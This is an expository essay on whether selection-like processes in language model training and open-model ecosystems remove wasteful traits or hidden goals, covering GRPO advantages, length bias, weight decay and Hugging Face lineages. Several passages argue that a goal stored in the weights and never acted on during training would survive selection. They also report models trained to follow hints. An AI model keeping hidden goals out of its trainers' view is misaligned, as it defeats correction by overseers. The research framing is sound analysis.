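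The models learned to predict code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many nested brackets. A heritable setting, α, determined what fraction of the training code kept its brackets. At α = 0, the model trained on the same code with all the brackets removed. A model scored well on the fitness test if it predicted valid code much better than code whose brackets were shuffled. The training text did not label code as valid or invalid.

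When Dalla Riva varied the setting directly, the score rose from about zero at α = 0 to 0.46 at α = 0.1 and 0.78 at α = 1. He then let recipes reproduce according to their test results. Over 25 generations, the average α rose from 0.47 to 0.89, with some reversals. In a companion experiment, it rose from 0.46 to 0.92, but the extra training text there included labels that stated whether the brackets balanced, so the test partly measured something the models had been trained on directly.

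Selection was strong in both experiments. If 0.47 and 0.89 were the shares of one of two competing types, the other type would have had a disadvantage of about 8.5% per generation. A 1% disadvantage would have raised the first type's share only from 47% to 53% over the same 25 generations. Dalla Riva gives no population size, so the possible effect of drift is unknown.

The result is good evidence that selection can change a recipe when successors inherit it and it affects their test results. It is not evidence about how selection acts on small disadvantages, because α changed the models' training data and fitness did not include compute. Dalla Riva considers his assumptions more plausible for such laboratory populations than for commercial markets. He thinks it would be a serious departure from those assumptions if engineers changed the objective during selection.

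### Differences between random seeds

Two runs with the same recipe do not produce the same model. A random seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the training text, and the results vary with it. Whether a laboratory can detect a 1% difference between recipes depends on the size of this variation.

Loss can vary quite little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with 300 million weights from different seeds, and their losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. If the average loss was about 3.5, a plausible value for such a model, the standard deviation was 0.23% of the average. A recipe with a loss 1% lower would then win more than 99% of comparisons between single runs.

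Benchmark scores can be much noisier. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on a method for cleaning web text, trained a model with 400 million weights from five seeds on each of two datasets. The better dataset gave an average score of 0.154 with a standard deviation of 0.0039, or 2.5% of the score. With that much noise, a recipe that was 1% better would win only 61% of single comparisons, and researchers would need about 35 runs of each recipe to pick the better one 95% of the time. The gap between the two datasets was 8.7%, large enough that the worst run on the better dataset still beat the best run on the other.

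*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its main comparisons, requiring a difference of at least about twice the standard deviation expected between two runs that differ only in their seed. With the noise in the *ReScraper* experiment, the threshold would be about 7%. Fine-tuning can also be noisy. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the error from having only 1,000 test questions, and earlier comparisons of recipes had relied on differences too small for the test to resolve.

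Larger models may vary less, but few researchers can afford the repeated training runs needed to check. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of training for a model with 1.6 billion weights, using three different sets of text. Across the three runs, the average score on ten tests was 55.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A difference of 1% would be well outside that variation, but three runs that share nine-tenths of their training probably understate the full variation.

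*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mostly reports one run per configuration, because one group of experiments on models with 3 billion weights already used about a trillion tokens. It adds two seeds for the most important configuration. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says repeated runs require too much compute at large scale and proposes measuring how much scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a single run. That method uses much less compute, but a single run cannot show what different starting weights would have produced.

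### Whether cost enters the comparison

Most sweeps test which settings make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, so a recipe gains no advantage by using less. Li and colleagues compared models with the same number of weights and training tokens, which therefore needed about the same number of operations. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* used 20 tokens per weight as its standard amount.

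Trials run by Karpathy's agent were instead limited by time, to about five minutes each. If an edit made every training step 2% slower, the model completed about 2% fewer steps, and its loss was higher unless the edit helped in some other way. Fixing the time instead of the number of tokens therefore makes training speed affect the comparison, even though loss is still the only score.

The computation needed to run a finished model depends heavily on its architecture. Yandex's 2026 model has 80 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them per token, compared with about 22 billion in the previous model. It therefore needs roughly 86% less arithmetic per token, excluding attention. It also replaces part of the usual attention with a type whose computation grows more slowly with text length. A developer chooses such large reductions deliberately. Once it has fixed the architecture,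 trials of different data or learning rates all produce models that need the same computation per token.

Their cost per task can still differ, because some models write more or need more attempts. The usual measures of a newly trained base model, such as loss, do not reflect this difference. Yandex counted some difficult problems as solved if any of 8 or 32 attempts was correct, so a model that needed 30 attempts could score as well as one that needed a single attempt. Developers have more direct control over length in later training, when they can reward shorter answers.

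Compute per token would be easy to include. A developer can count the operations an architecture needs without training it, and the count has no random error. A 1% reduction is therefore visible immediately, while any resulting loss of quality might not be. Suppose a new design uses less compute and is exactly as good as the existing one, and a laboratory compares one run of each on a benchmark as noisy as the one in the *ReScraper* experiment. In 29% of such comparisons, the new design would score at least 2% worse by chance, and a developer who trusted the scores might well reject it.

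## Updates inside a single training run

Each training run that a laboratory compares with others consists of many small updates to the model's weights. For a run on 100 billion tokens, the batch-size formula that Li and colleagues fitted gives about 1.1 million tokens per update, or about 90,000 updates. If each update were a round of selection, even a trait with a disadvantage of 0.1% per update would fall in frequency from 99% to 1% in about a tenth of the run.

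In most of these updates, however, nothing competes. During pre-training, the model reads existing text, and an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to make the next token more probable. The case for counting updates as rounds of selection is much stronger in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

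### How GRPO compares answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind. DeepSeek used it again for V3, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, and for its reasoning model R1. Each GRPO cycle has five steps.

1. The model answers the same question several times. Random sampling makes the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not.
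3. The program turns each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.
5. The changed model answers new questions.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

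where R is the reward. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Most versions also limit how far one update can change a token's probability, and many add a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO uses the group average instead. An answer's advantage therefore depends entirely on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights, apart from any penalty for moving away from the earlier copy. A model that gets each answer right 90% of the time will get all eight right on 43% of questions, so even in GRPO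 many questions may involve no selection for correctness.

### A population of answers

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat all the answers a model could give as a population. An answer's share of the population is the probability that the model gives it, and an update changes these shares. From this they derive Price's equation for a single update:

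ΔT = Cov(ω, z) + E[ω Δz]

T is the average score of the answers on some trait, and z is the score of a single answer. The ratio ω is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and it serves as relative fitness. The covariance is again the selection term. The last term, called transmission, measures any change in the same answer's score from one version of the model to the next.

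Suppose 20% of answers contain an unnecessary caveat, and an update makes each of those answers 10% more probable. Their share rises to 22%, so the selection term is 0.02. The transmission term is zero because whether a given answer contains a caveat doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. Neither does its length, so the average number of tokens per answer can change only through the selection term.

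The derivation uses only the probabilities before and after the update, not the rewards, so the equation would hold equally well if someone changed the weights at random. Close agreement between the equation and measured changes therefore shows that the researchers sampled enough answers, not that training is Darwinian. Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, since calculating ω requires the updated model. A GRPO update resembles selection because a comparison between differing answers determines ω.

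Their experiments are more informative about which traits such a comparison favours. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave every answer a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. They also gave some answers an inert trait that was either more or less common among the good ones. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was less common, although it never affected the reward. This is hitchhiking in Godfrey-Smith's sense. A trait that no answer showed could not spread, however strongly it might have correlated with quality.

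The experiment with a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, used multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Except in one set of runs without hints, each prompt also contained a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D. The hint was correct in 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of cases, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

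The researchers then measured how much wrong hints changed the model's answers to 512 other questions. Models that had trained with hints of 50% accuracy or more followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models that had trained with 10% or 25% accuracy, or with none. The summed selection terms differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the hint.

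By Godfrey-Smith's causal condition, training probably selected hint-following itself. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that is poor at arithmetic earns more reward by copying a hint that is right half the time. Soubki and colleagues count hint-following as hitchhiking because the reward did not target agreement with hints, but the simulation is the clearer case of a trait that spread without helping.

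### The case for calling it development

Dalla Riva treats updates as development within one individual and says that Price's equation applies to populations of trained models, not to gradient descent. Gradient descent is the procedure that moves each weight in the direction that improves the objective.

There are good reasons not to count an update as a generation. One set of weights exists before the update and one after it, so there are no competing sets to select among. The update also doesn't have to wait for a better variant to appear, because the gradient gives a direction for changing every weight at once. A biologist would not count an athlete's training sessions as generations, even though each session builds on the last.

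Answers also differ from organisms in how they reproduce. An update that makes one answer more probable changes weights that all answers share, whereas an organism reproduces without altering other organisms' genes. The update can therefore change the model's behaviour on questions that were not in the batch. In the hint experiment, the models' habit extended to new questions and to reworded hints.

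The two views are compatible if one is about answers and the other is about sets of weights. Similarly, the immune system selects among cells while the body remains one organism. In GRPO, answers differ, the group comparison ranks them, and later answers inherit what the update favoured, so answers pass the first three tests for a round of selection. Sets of weights fail the first test because there is only one set. Pre-training updates contain neither kind of round, because there is only one set of weights and the model does not produce rival answers to compare.

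### A goal stored in the weights

If updates count as development, a training run contains no rounds of selection on a goal in the weights, no matter how long it lasts. The gradient can still weaken the goal directly if pursuing it lowers the reward, much as learning closes the gap in Lo and Zhao's model without one lineage replacing another.

If updates are rounds of selection among answers, they select for or against a goal only through its effects on the answers the model gives in training. A goal that changes none of those answers has no selection coefficient, so a million updates would select for it no more than ten would. If the goal does change the answers, whether it spreads depends on how well they score. A goal that makes the model check its work more carefully could spread because of the checking, even if it also makes every answer 5% longer.

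Both views therefore predict that a goal will survive if the model never acts on it during training, unless updates made for other reasons disturb it. The second experiment by Soubki and colleagues suggests that such disturbance can be large. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 features of its internal activity, which they had identified with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate components. At the start, five features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither.

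In the first version, the researchers allowed changes only in the layers after the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and transmission was zero. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers less active, until they levelled off after three to five updates, while correctness kept improving. Across the ten features, the change that the selection term predicted for each update correlated with the measured change at 0.98.

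In the next experiment, training could change every layer. The average size of the transmission term was 55% of the average measured change for the five features associated with correct answers, and 2% for the five associated with wrong answers. Over the first three updates of one run, selection on answers raised one feature by 0.10, but the updates also weakened its response to the same text by 0.15, so it fell by about 0.05. The two effects had opposite signs in all three runs and in a check with fresh answers.

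The scores of the answers therefore do not fully determine what happens to a goal stored in the weights. Training may weaken an internal trait that selection favours, and could presumably strengthen one that selection opposes. However, the features here had no interpretation, and one small model trained for 20 updates is weak evidence of how often this would happen to anything as complicated as a goal.

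### How many updates a run has

Published reinforcement-learning runs vary widely in length. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a run of 1,500 updates with eight answers sampled at each step. If a type of answer started at 99% of the population and had a 1% disadvantage in each of 1,500 rounds, it would fall to almost nothing. With a 0.1% disadvantage, it would still make up about 96% of the population.

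Even in GRPO, there can be more updates than rounds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model with 32 billion weights on 512 answers per update, 16 for each of 32 questions. To save time, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at once and divided them among 16 updates, so the answers used in the last update came from weights 15 updates old. If a new generation begins only when the changed model produces new answers, 400 updates in this run made up 25 generations.

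That run also penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 updates. Such a penalty discourages losing old behaviors as well as gaining new ones, so a wasteful behavior in the reference copy is partly protected until selection against it outweighs the penalty.

### A reward with a length penalty

Most rewards in these experiments depend on correctness alone. To make training select against waste, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest for unwanted traits in general. Applied to length, the reward might be

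R = correctness − 0.1 × (number of tokens / 1,000)

where correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose that the model has a lean way of answering, which takes 1,000 tokens, and a wasteful one, which takes 1,020 and is equally likely to be correct. A correct lean answer earns 0.900 and a correct wasteful one 0.898. The table gives the advantages in a group of eight with four answers of each type. In the first case, two answers of each type are correct.

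| Answers in the group | Lean, correct | Wasteful, correct | Lean, wrong | Wasteful, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, four wrong | +1.002 | +0.998 | −0.998 | −1.002 |
| All eight correct | +1 | −1 | none | none |

When the group contains both correct and wrong answers, the difference between lean and wasteful answers is 0.004, a five-hundredth of the difference between correct and wrong ones. When all the answers are correct, the same 20 tokens make as much difference as correctness did in the mixed group, because length is the only source of variation and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. Reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 would leave the second row unchanged. A developer who expects a small penalty to have a small effect may therefore be wrong about every question that the model finds easy.

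Real answers vary in length for many other reasons, which weakens this effect. If lengths in a group of correct answers have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the extra 20 tokens lower a wasteful answer's advantage by about 0.1 on average, not by 2.

The experiment with internal features gives a rough way to convert differences in advantage into numbers of updates. The share of correct answers rose from 16% to 63% over about 17 updates, so the odds of a wrong answer fell by about 12% per update. Correct and wrong answers differed by two units of advantage or slightly more. If smaller differences have proportionally smaller effects, a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,400 updates to reduce the wasteful type from 99% to 1%, and a difference of 0.004 would take about 36,000. A run of 1,500 updates could therefore remove a 2% excess if the model got nearly all its answers right, but would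 hardly affect it on questions of medium difficulty. These estimates assume proportionality, and other learning rates or larger models could change both by a factor of several.

Developers use rewards that depend on length. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 (2025) with one that favoured shorter correct answers, and researchers trained L1, also from 2025, to keep to a length given in the prompt. Such a reward can directly select a shorter way of answering, even if models don't compete and no customer cares about cost.

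### Longer answers from a reward for correctness

Without a length penalty, training has often made answers longer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rewards for accuracy and format only. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that the average length of its answers and its performance rose during training. Many people took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason, and some of it may have been. An answer that works through a problem step by step is more likely to be correct, so selection for correctness can favour it even though it takes more compute.

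*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified another cause in GRPO itself. The standard version divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. It therefore penalises each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer half as much as each token of a wrong 500-token answer, and the model learns to prefer long wrong answers to short ones. Among correct answers, it rewards each token of a short answer more, so the model learns to prefer short ones.

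They tested Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. In the example with eight correct answers, it would give advantages of only plus and minus 0.001, in keeping with the small penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose, but under standard GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Since the two versions used the same reward, part of the growth must have come from the update rule.

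*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a different comparison, between fine-tuning a model on only its own correct answers and fine-tuning it on both its correct and wrong answers. The second method produced longer output, which fits the explanation that output grows because training pushes only weakly against long wrong answers.

The growth can be as large as the costs the cost argument is about. *R²PO* (2026), which proposes a modified form of GRPO, measured the length of answers to 100 school mathematics questions before training and after 100 updates of ordinary GRPO. Correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong answers grew 5%, from 281 to 295 tokens. The sample is small and may have included few wrong answers. Still, this growth is the opposite of what the cost argument predicts, and it occurred even though the reward did not favor longer answers.

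Researchers disagree about when the bias matters. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard questions lengthen answers until the model can solve the majority, because most attempts are wrong. But the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If two of eight answers are correct, those two carry as much total weight as the six wrong ones, so wrong answers don't outweigh correct ones just because there are more of them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point and considers the effect in GRPO fairly minor.

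The same paper reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that adjusts the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. GSPO discards more of the training signal when an answer's probability has changed too far, and what remains comes mostly from correct answers. The model's answers then tend to keep getting shorter. A developer who switched between the two methods could reverse the trend in answer length without changing the reward or considering cost.

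Other fixes change the balance again. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes DAPO, a method that gives every token in every answer equal weight, and proposes letting the model learn the weighting instead. It also reports that reward models, which stand in for human judges, often favour longer answers. When they do, selection on answers directly favours length, even if the extra length is waste.

Some of the extra text may have spread because it appeared alongside rewarded behavior, not because it improved the answers. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with such passages were not necessarily more accurate. Training could amplify this existing habit, which uses extra tokens each time.

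The division by length has spread from project to project. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found it in all of them, although the formula for PPO does not call for it and some of the code is older than GRPO. They suspect it came from pre-training code, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm. If so, programmers made a small mistake by carrying it into a setting where it makes models more expensive to run, and the mistake survived years of reuse.

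### Weight decay

Weight decay might seem a better candidate for removing a useless goal, because it acts on the weights themselves. Many training runs use it to multiply each weight by a number slightly below one at every update. The gradient restores weights that help reduce the loss, while weights that do nothing useful shrink.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.003% per update. Over 90,000 updates, a weight that had no effect on the loss would fall to about 7% of its starting size if both settings stayed constant. In reinforcement learning, the effect is often negligible. At the learning rate of one millionth used in the 1,500-update run, the same decay setting would shrink such a weight by only 0.015% in total. Soubki and colleagues set weight decay to zero in both of their experiments with language models, so it did not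 affect their results.

In a related result about simplicity, Dalla Riva proves that if an objective explicitly penalizes every distinction a model keeps, the first distinctions worth merging are those that improve its predictions least relative to their complexity. A superfluous goal might be lost in the same way if it depended on distinctions with little predictive value. However, he warns that the theorem does not show that ordinary weight decay has this effect.

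Neither pressure depends on how much compute a task takes. A dense model that has lost most of an idle goal to weight decay has smaller weights but the same number of them, so it still does the same arithmetic for each token. Weight decay also penalizes a useful skill that depends on large weights more than a habit that depends on a few small ones, even if the habit makes every answer 5% longer.

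## Fine-tuned, merged and compressed variants

If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train them further on new examples (fine-tuning), combine them with the weights of a related model (merging), or compress them so the model runs on a laptop. Each result is a variant, which someone else can use as the starting point for another. Both companies and hobbyists make variants. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that most American open models above 100 billion weights build on Chinese ones.

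People share variants mainly on Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from. Outsiders can use these records to trace family trees that a company would normally keep secret. The site hosted over 300,000 models in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives 2.96 million for August 2026, up from 2.43 million that January.

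The number of variants can grow without adding rounds of selection. If a million people each fine-tune the same base model, their models are siblings and make up one round at most. If one person fine-tunes the base model and four others follow in sequence, each starting from the previous person's model, the last model is five generations from the base.

### The shape of the family trees

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models and linked models to the parents their uploaders had named. To study inheritance over several generations, they kept only the links between fine-tunes and their parents. They left out merges, which have more than one parent. They also left out compressed models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model without replacing it), because these rarely have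 offspring.

That left 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent. Because each has only one, every chain of three models ends in a different fine-tune, at least two steps from the top of its tree. There were 40,922 of these chains, and 10,965 chains of four models, which end at least three steps from the top. The table shows the resulting distribution. The last column shows how far the odds of a type with a 5% disadvantage would fall if every step were a full round of selection.

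| Fine-tuning steps from the top of the tree | Fine-tunes | Share | Odds relative to the start, s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 150,150 | 78.6% | 95% |
| Two | 29,957 | 15.7% | 90% |
| Three or more | 10,965 | 5.7% | 86% or less |

The trees are much wider than they are deep. The same data contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, or models fine-tuned from the same parent. Judging by the number of sibling triples, a randomly chosen pair has a parent with about 4,800 fine-tunes on average.

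A few lineages are much longer. When Laufer and colleagues included every kind of variant and followed only the first-listed parent of each merge, the deepest trees reached nearly 40 generations. Developers have shared models on Hugging Face since 2019, so 40 steps by mid-2025 would have averaged at most about two months each.

IBM's Granite 3.1 family gives a similar limit. IBM released the base model in December 2024, and Laufer and colleagues, who published their study in August 2025, found 147 models in its family tree, spanning five generations. The base model had 18 children: 13 compressed versions and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children. If the base counts as the first generation, its most distant descendants are four steps away, and those steps took two months or less on average. At two months per round, a type with a 5% disadvantage would need about 30 years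 to fall from 99% of a large population to 1%.

The real chains are probably longer than the records show. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, found that uploaders had left more than half of the labels for the method of reuse empty, and trained a program to infer the missing labels from tags and configuration files. Among 317,133 language models, this raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788, though the length of each chain did not necessarily increase in proportion. Many merges that had looked isolated turned out to be steps in a longer series.

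### Lineages that end with their base model

Engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face (2026). When a better base model appears, developers can start again from its weights. If they do, the older model's variants have no further successors, and the effects of selection on their weights are lost. Even if developers added a generation every week for six weeks, a type with a 5% disadvantage would fall only from 50% of the population to 42%.

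A developer who replaces a base model can still pass on some habits, including wasteful ones, by fine-tuning each new base model on the same dataset. The lineage then runs through the data and gains only one generation per base model.

Steady growth in a family of models can hide this turnover. Hugging Face counted 151,448 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Developers added 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. But Qwen includes many separately released base models, and Laufer and colleagues put even two sizes of Qwen1.5 in separate family trees, so the variants do not all descend from one ancestor.

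### Which variants leave successors

Users strongly favour a small minority of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on Hugging Face, accounted for 49.6% of downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. (Hugging Face's 2026 article attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently because Longpre and colleagues had selected the top 200 of each week.) According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads by August 2026, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads.

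Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025, but the later percentages imply about 426,000, so the two sets of figures must count downloads differently.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep downloading a small model that hardly anyone uses. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that year, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. Only one of them was also among the 25 most liked models, as The AI Wire reports.

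For selection, the number of successors each model has matters more than either measure. At least 79% of the fine-tunes in Laufer and colleagues' network had no fine-tuned child, because the 40,922 fine-tunes made from other fine-tunes can have at most 40,922 different parents. When so few models have successors, selection can be strong, but only if developers consistently choose parents for the trait in question. If they choose for other reasons, the small number of parents increases drift instead.

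Popularity appears to be an unreliable guide even to quality. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) tested over 2,000 models, comparing only fine-tunes of a shared ancestor. Every family tree included unpopular models that performed better overall than the popular base versions. If users overlook differences that a benchmark can detect, they are unlikely to notice that one model writes 1,020 tokens where another writes 1,000.

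The researchers compared models within a tree so that all would cost the same to run. Sibling fine-tunes normally have the same number of weights, so competition among them can favour shorter answers or fewer failures, but not a lower cost per token.

Other features probably predict popularity better than small savings do. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer model cards (the pages that document a model), more code examples and more links to papers and software. These are associations, and developers may write better documentation for models they expect to be popular.

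### Traits that change on the way down

Model cards also show how inheritance can work against selection. Popular models have longer cards, but Laufer and colleagues found that a child's card is on average only about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of variants have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated", which come from fine-tuning software. If popular models leave more successors, selection favours long cards. Cards still become shorter with each generation because the change between parent and offspring outweighs the covariance in Price's equation.

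Other recorded traits change quickly too. Across about 320,000 parent-child links, the licence differed in 15% and the stated task in 23%. Variants usually list fewer languages than their parents, and the changes mostly favour English. Most changes go in a consistent direction, so siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce.

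If 15% of successors lost a trait at every step and none regained it, half would have lost it after just over four steps. By comparison, a 5% disadvantage takes 13 to 14 rounds to halve a trait's odds. However, the measured traits are entries in a model's description, such as its licence, which an uploader can change without changing the model's behaviour.

A model's weights retain good evidence of its ancestry. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method that uses the weights of two related models to determine which descends from the other. After the researchers compressed every model in three families to 8 bits per weight, the method still correctly identified the parent in all 37 parent-child pairs when it used all the available comparisons. This is evidence that a variant keeps much of what its parent stored, but it does not prove that any particular goal has survived.

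### Children with several parents

Developers can merge models that descend from the same base by adding up the changes that fine-tuning made to each. With two parents, a common form of the calculation is

child = base + λ₁ × (parent 1 − base) + λ₂ × (parent 2 − base)

The subtraction applies to each weight separately, and the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each parent's change the child receives. If both are one half, the child is the average of its parents. It needs no further training and has the same number of weights as each parent. Some other methods stack layers from several models, which can make the child larger and need more compute to run.

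In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to choose how to merge a Japanese-language model with models trained for mathematics. *EvoGM* (2026) describes a later method that starts with several sets of merging coefficients, including an equal average and each parent alone. It scores the resulting models on test questions and uses the best merged models as parents in the next round. Each round therefore builds on weights from the previous one, as in population-based training.

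The number of rounds depends on how many tests a developer can run. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that scoring the candidates requires running large models repeatedly, so most people with one graphics processor cannot use the method. If a search compares 20 candidates per round on 1,000 questions each, ten rounds require 200,000 answers, while the 914 rounds needed to remove a trait with a 1% disadvantage require about 18 million.

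Searches of this kind look for much larger gains. *Model Merging* reports that MERGE³, a method that reduces the computation needed for testing, combined a strong mathematics model with language-specific ones and achieved 10% to 20% higher accuracy than standard merging. The search selects for accuracy, and all candidates in a weight-averaging search need the same computation per token. Such a search therefore has real rounds of selection but does not directly favor models that need less computation to run.

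Merging could, in principle, separate a useful skill from a wasteful habit that had spread with it. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, which lets organisms inherit one parent's advantage without all of that parent's defects. A single coefficient per parent would weaken the skill and the habit together. Separate coefficients for each layer could keep the skill and drop the habit if the two depend on different layers, but a search that ignores output length would not favor that result.

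Merging is also uncommon. Among the frequently downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues examined, merged models received 3.8% of downloads in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025.

### What compression removes

People compress models to make them cheaper to run. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The number of weights stays the same, but the processor has less data to fetch, so the model usually runs faster. Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

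*Pruning* deletes parts of the network that seem to contribute little, such as single weights or whole attention heads (the units of an attention layer). Ajibode and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed many attention heads with little loss of accuracy. Deleting whole heads directly reduces the amount of computation, but deleting scattered weights saves time only if the software and hardware can skip them.

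*Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model starts with different weights, so it inherits a behaviour only if that behaviour appears in the larger model's outputs used for training.

The amount lost depends heavily on the method. *StatQAT* (2026) compares several ways of reducing a model with 125 million weights from 16 bits to 4. The original averaged 41.3% on eight tests, and the 4-bit versions averaged between 34.6% and 41.0%. One version's score fell from 57.8% to 43.6% on yes-or-no reading questions, but only from 20.3% to 19.5% on difficult science questions. The original's science score was already below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little ability to lose.

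Whether compression removes rarely used behaviour first depends on the method. Pruning that scores each part of a model by its effect on sample text can delete parts that matter only for text missing from the sample. Distillation has a similar bias. When Hintze trained a new model to imitate Qwen3-0.6B, the child agreed with its parent less on text unlike the parent's own writing. Quantisation rounds weights regardless of how often the model uses them, so there is no particular reason to expect rarely used behaviour to disappear first.

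Rounding a model's weights could weaken a habit that fine-tuning has only just added through small changes. If fine-tuning moved each weight by a tenth of the distance between two allowed values, about 90% of the weights would round to the same value as before, and the rest would move by a whole step. The average change would survive, but in a much coarser form.

None of these methods identifies behaviour that increases the compute a task needs. Pruning and distillation may even keep a habit that lengthens every answer and remove a goal that the model almost never acts on, although the goal adds almost nothing to the average compute per task.

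### Large savings on short branches

Developers who compress models want large savings. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for weights by 75%, and even going from 5 bits to 4 saves 20%. Someone choosing between these versions has little reason to care about a trait that changes the cost by 1%. But even if compression halves the cost of each token, a model that writes 2% too much still costs 2% more than an equally compressed model that doesn't.

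Compressed models also rarely leave successors. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that 99.41% of quantised models on Hugging Face had no children. People typically prefer to fine-tune or merge the uncompressed version because it performs better. Strong selection for low cost can thus determine which version people run without affecting the next generation. The AI Wire counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format often used for compressed models on personal computers. Qwen published only 54 of them.

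The pattern may be changing. The report that Constellation Research quotes lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of variants in 2026. Unsloth publishes both quantised models and models prepared for fine-tuning, so some of its compressed models may now have descendants.

Running costs can also affect which family of models developers build on. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, although there are far more of them. To adjust for this, the ATOM Project, which tracks the adoption of open models, compared leading models of each size. Hugging Face reports that in that comparison, models with 1 to 9 billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

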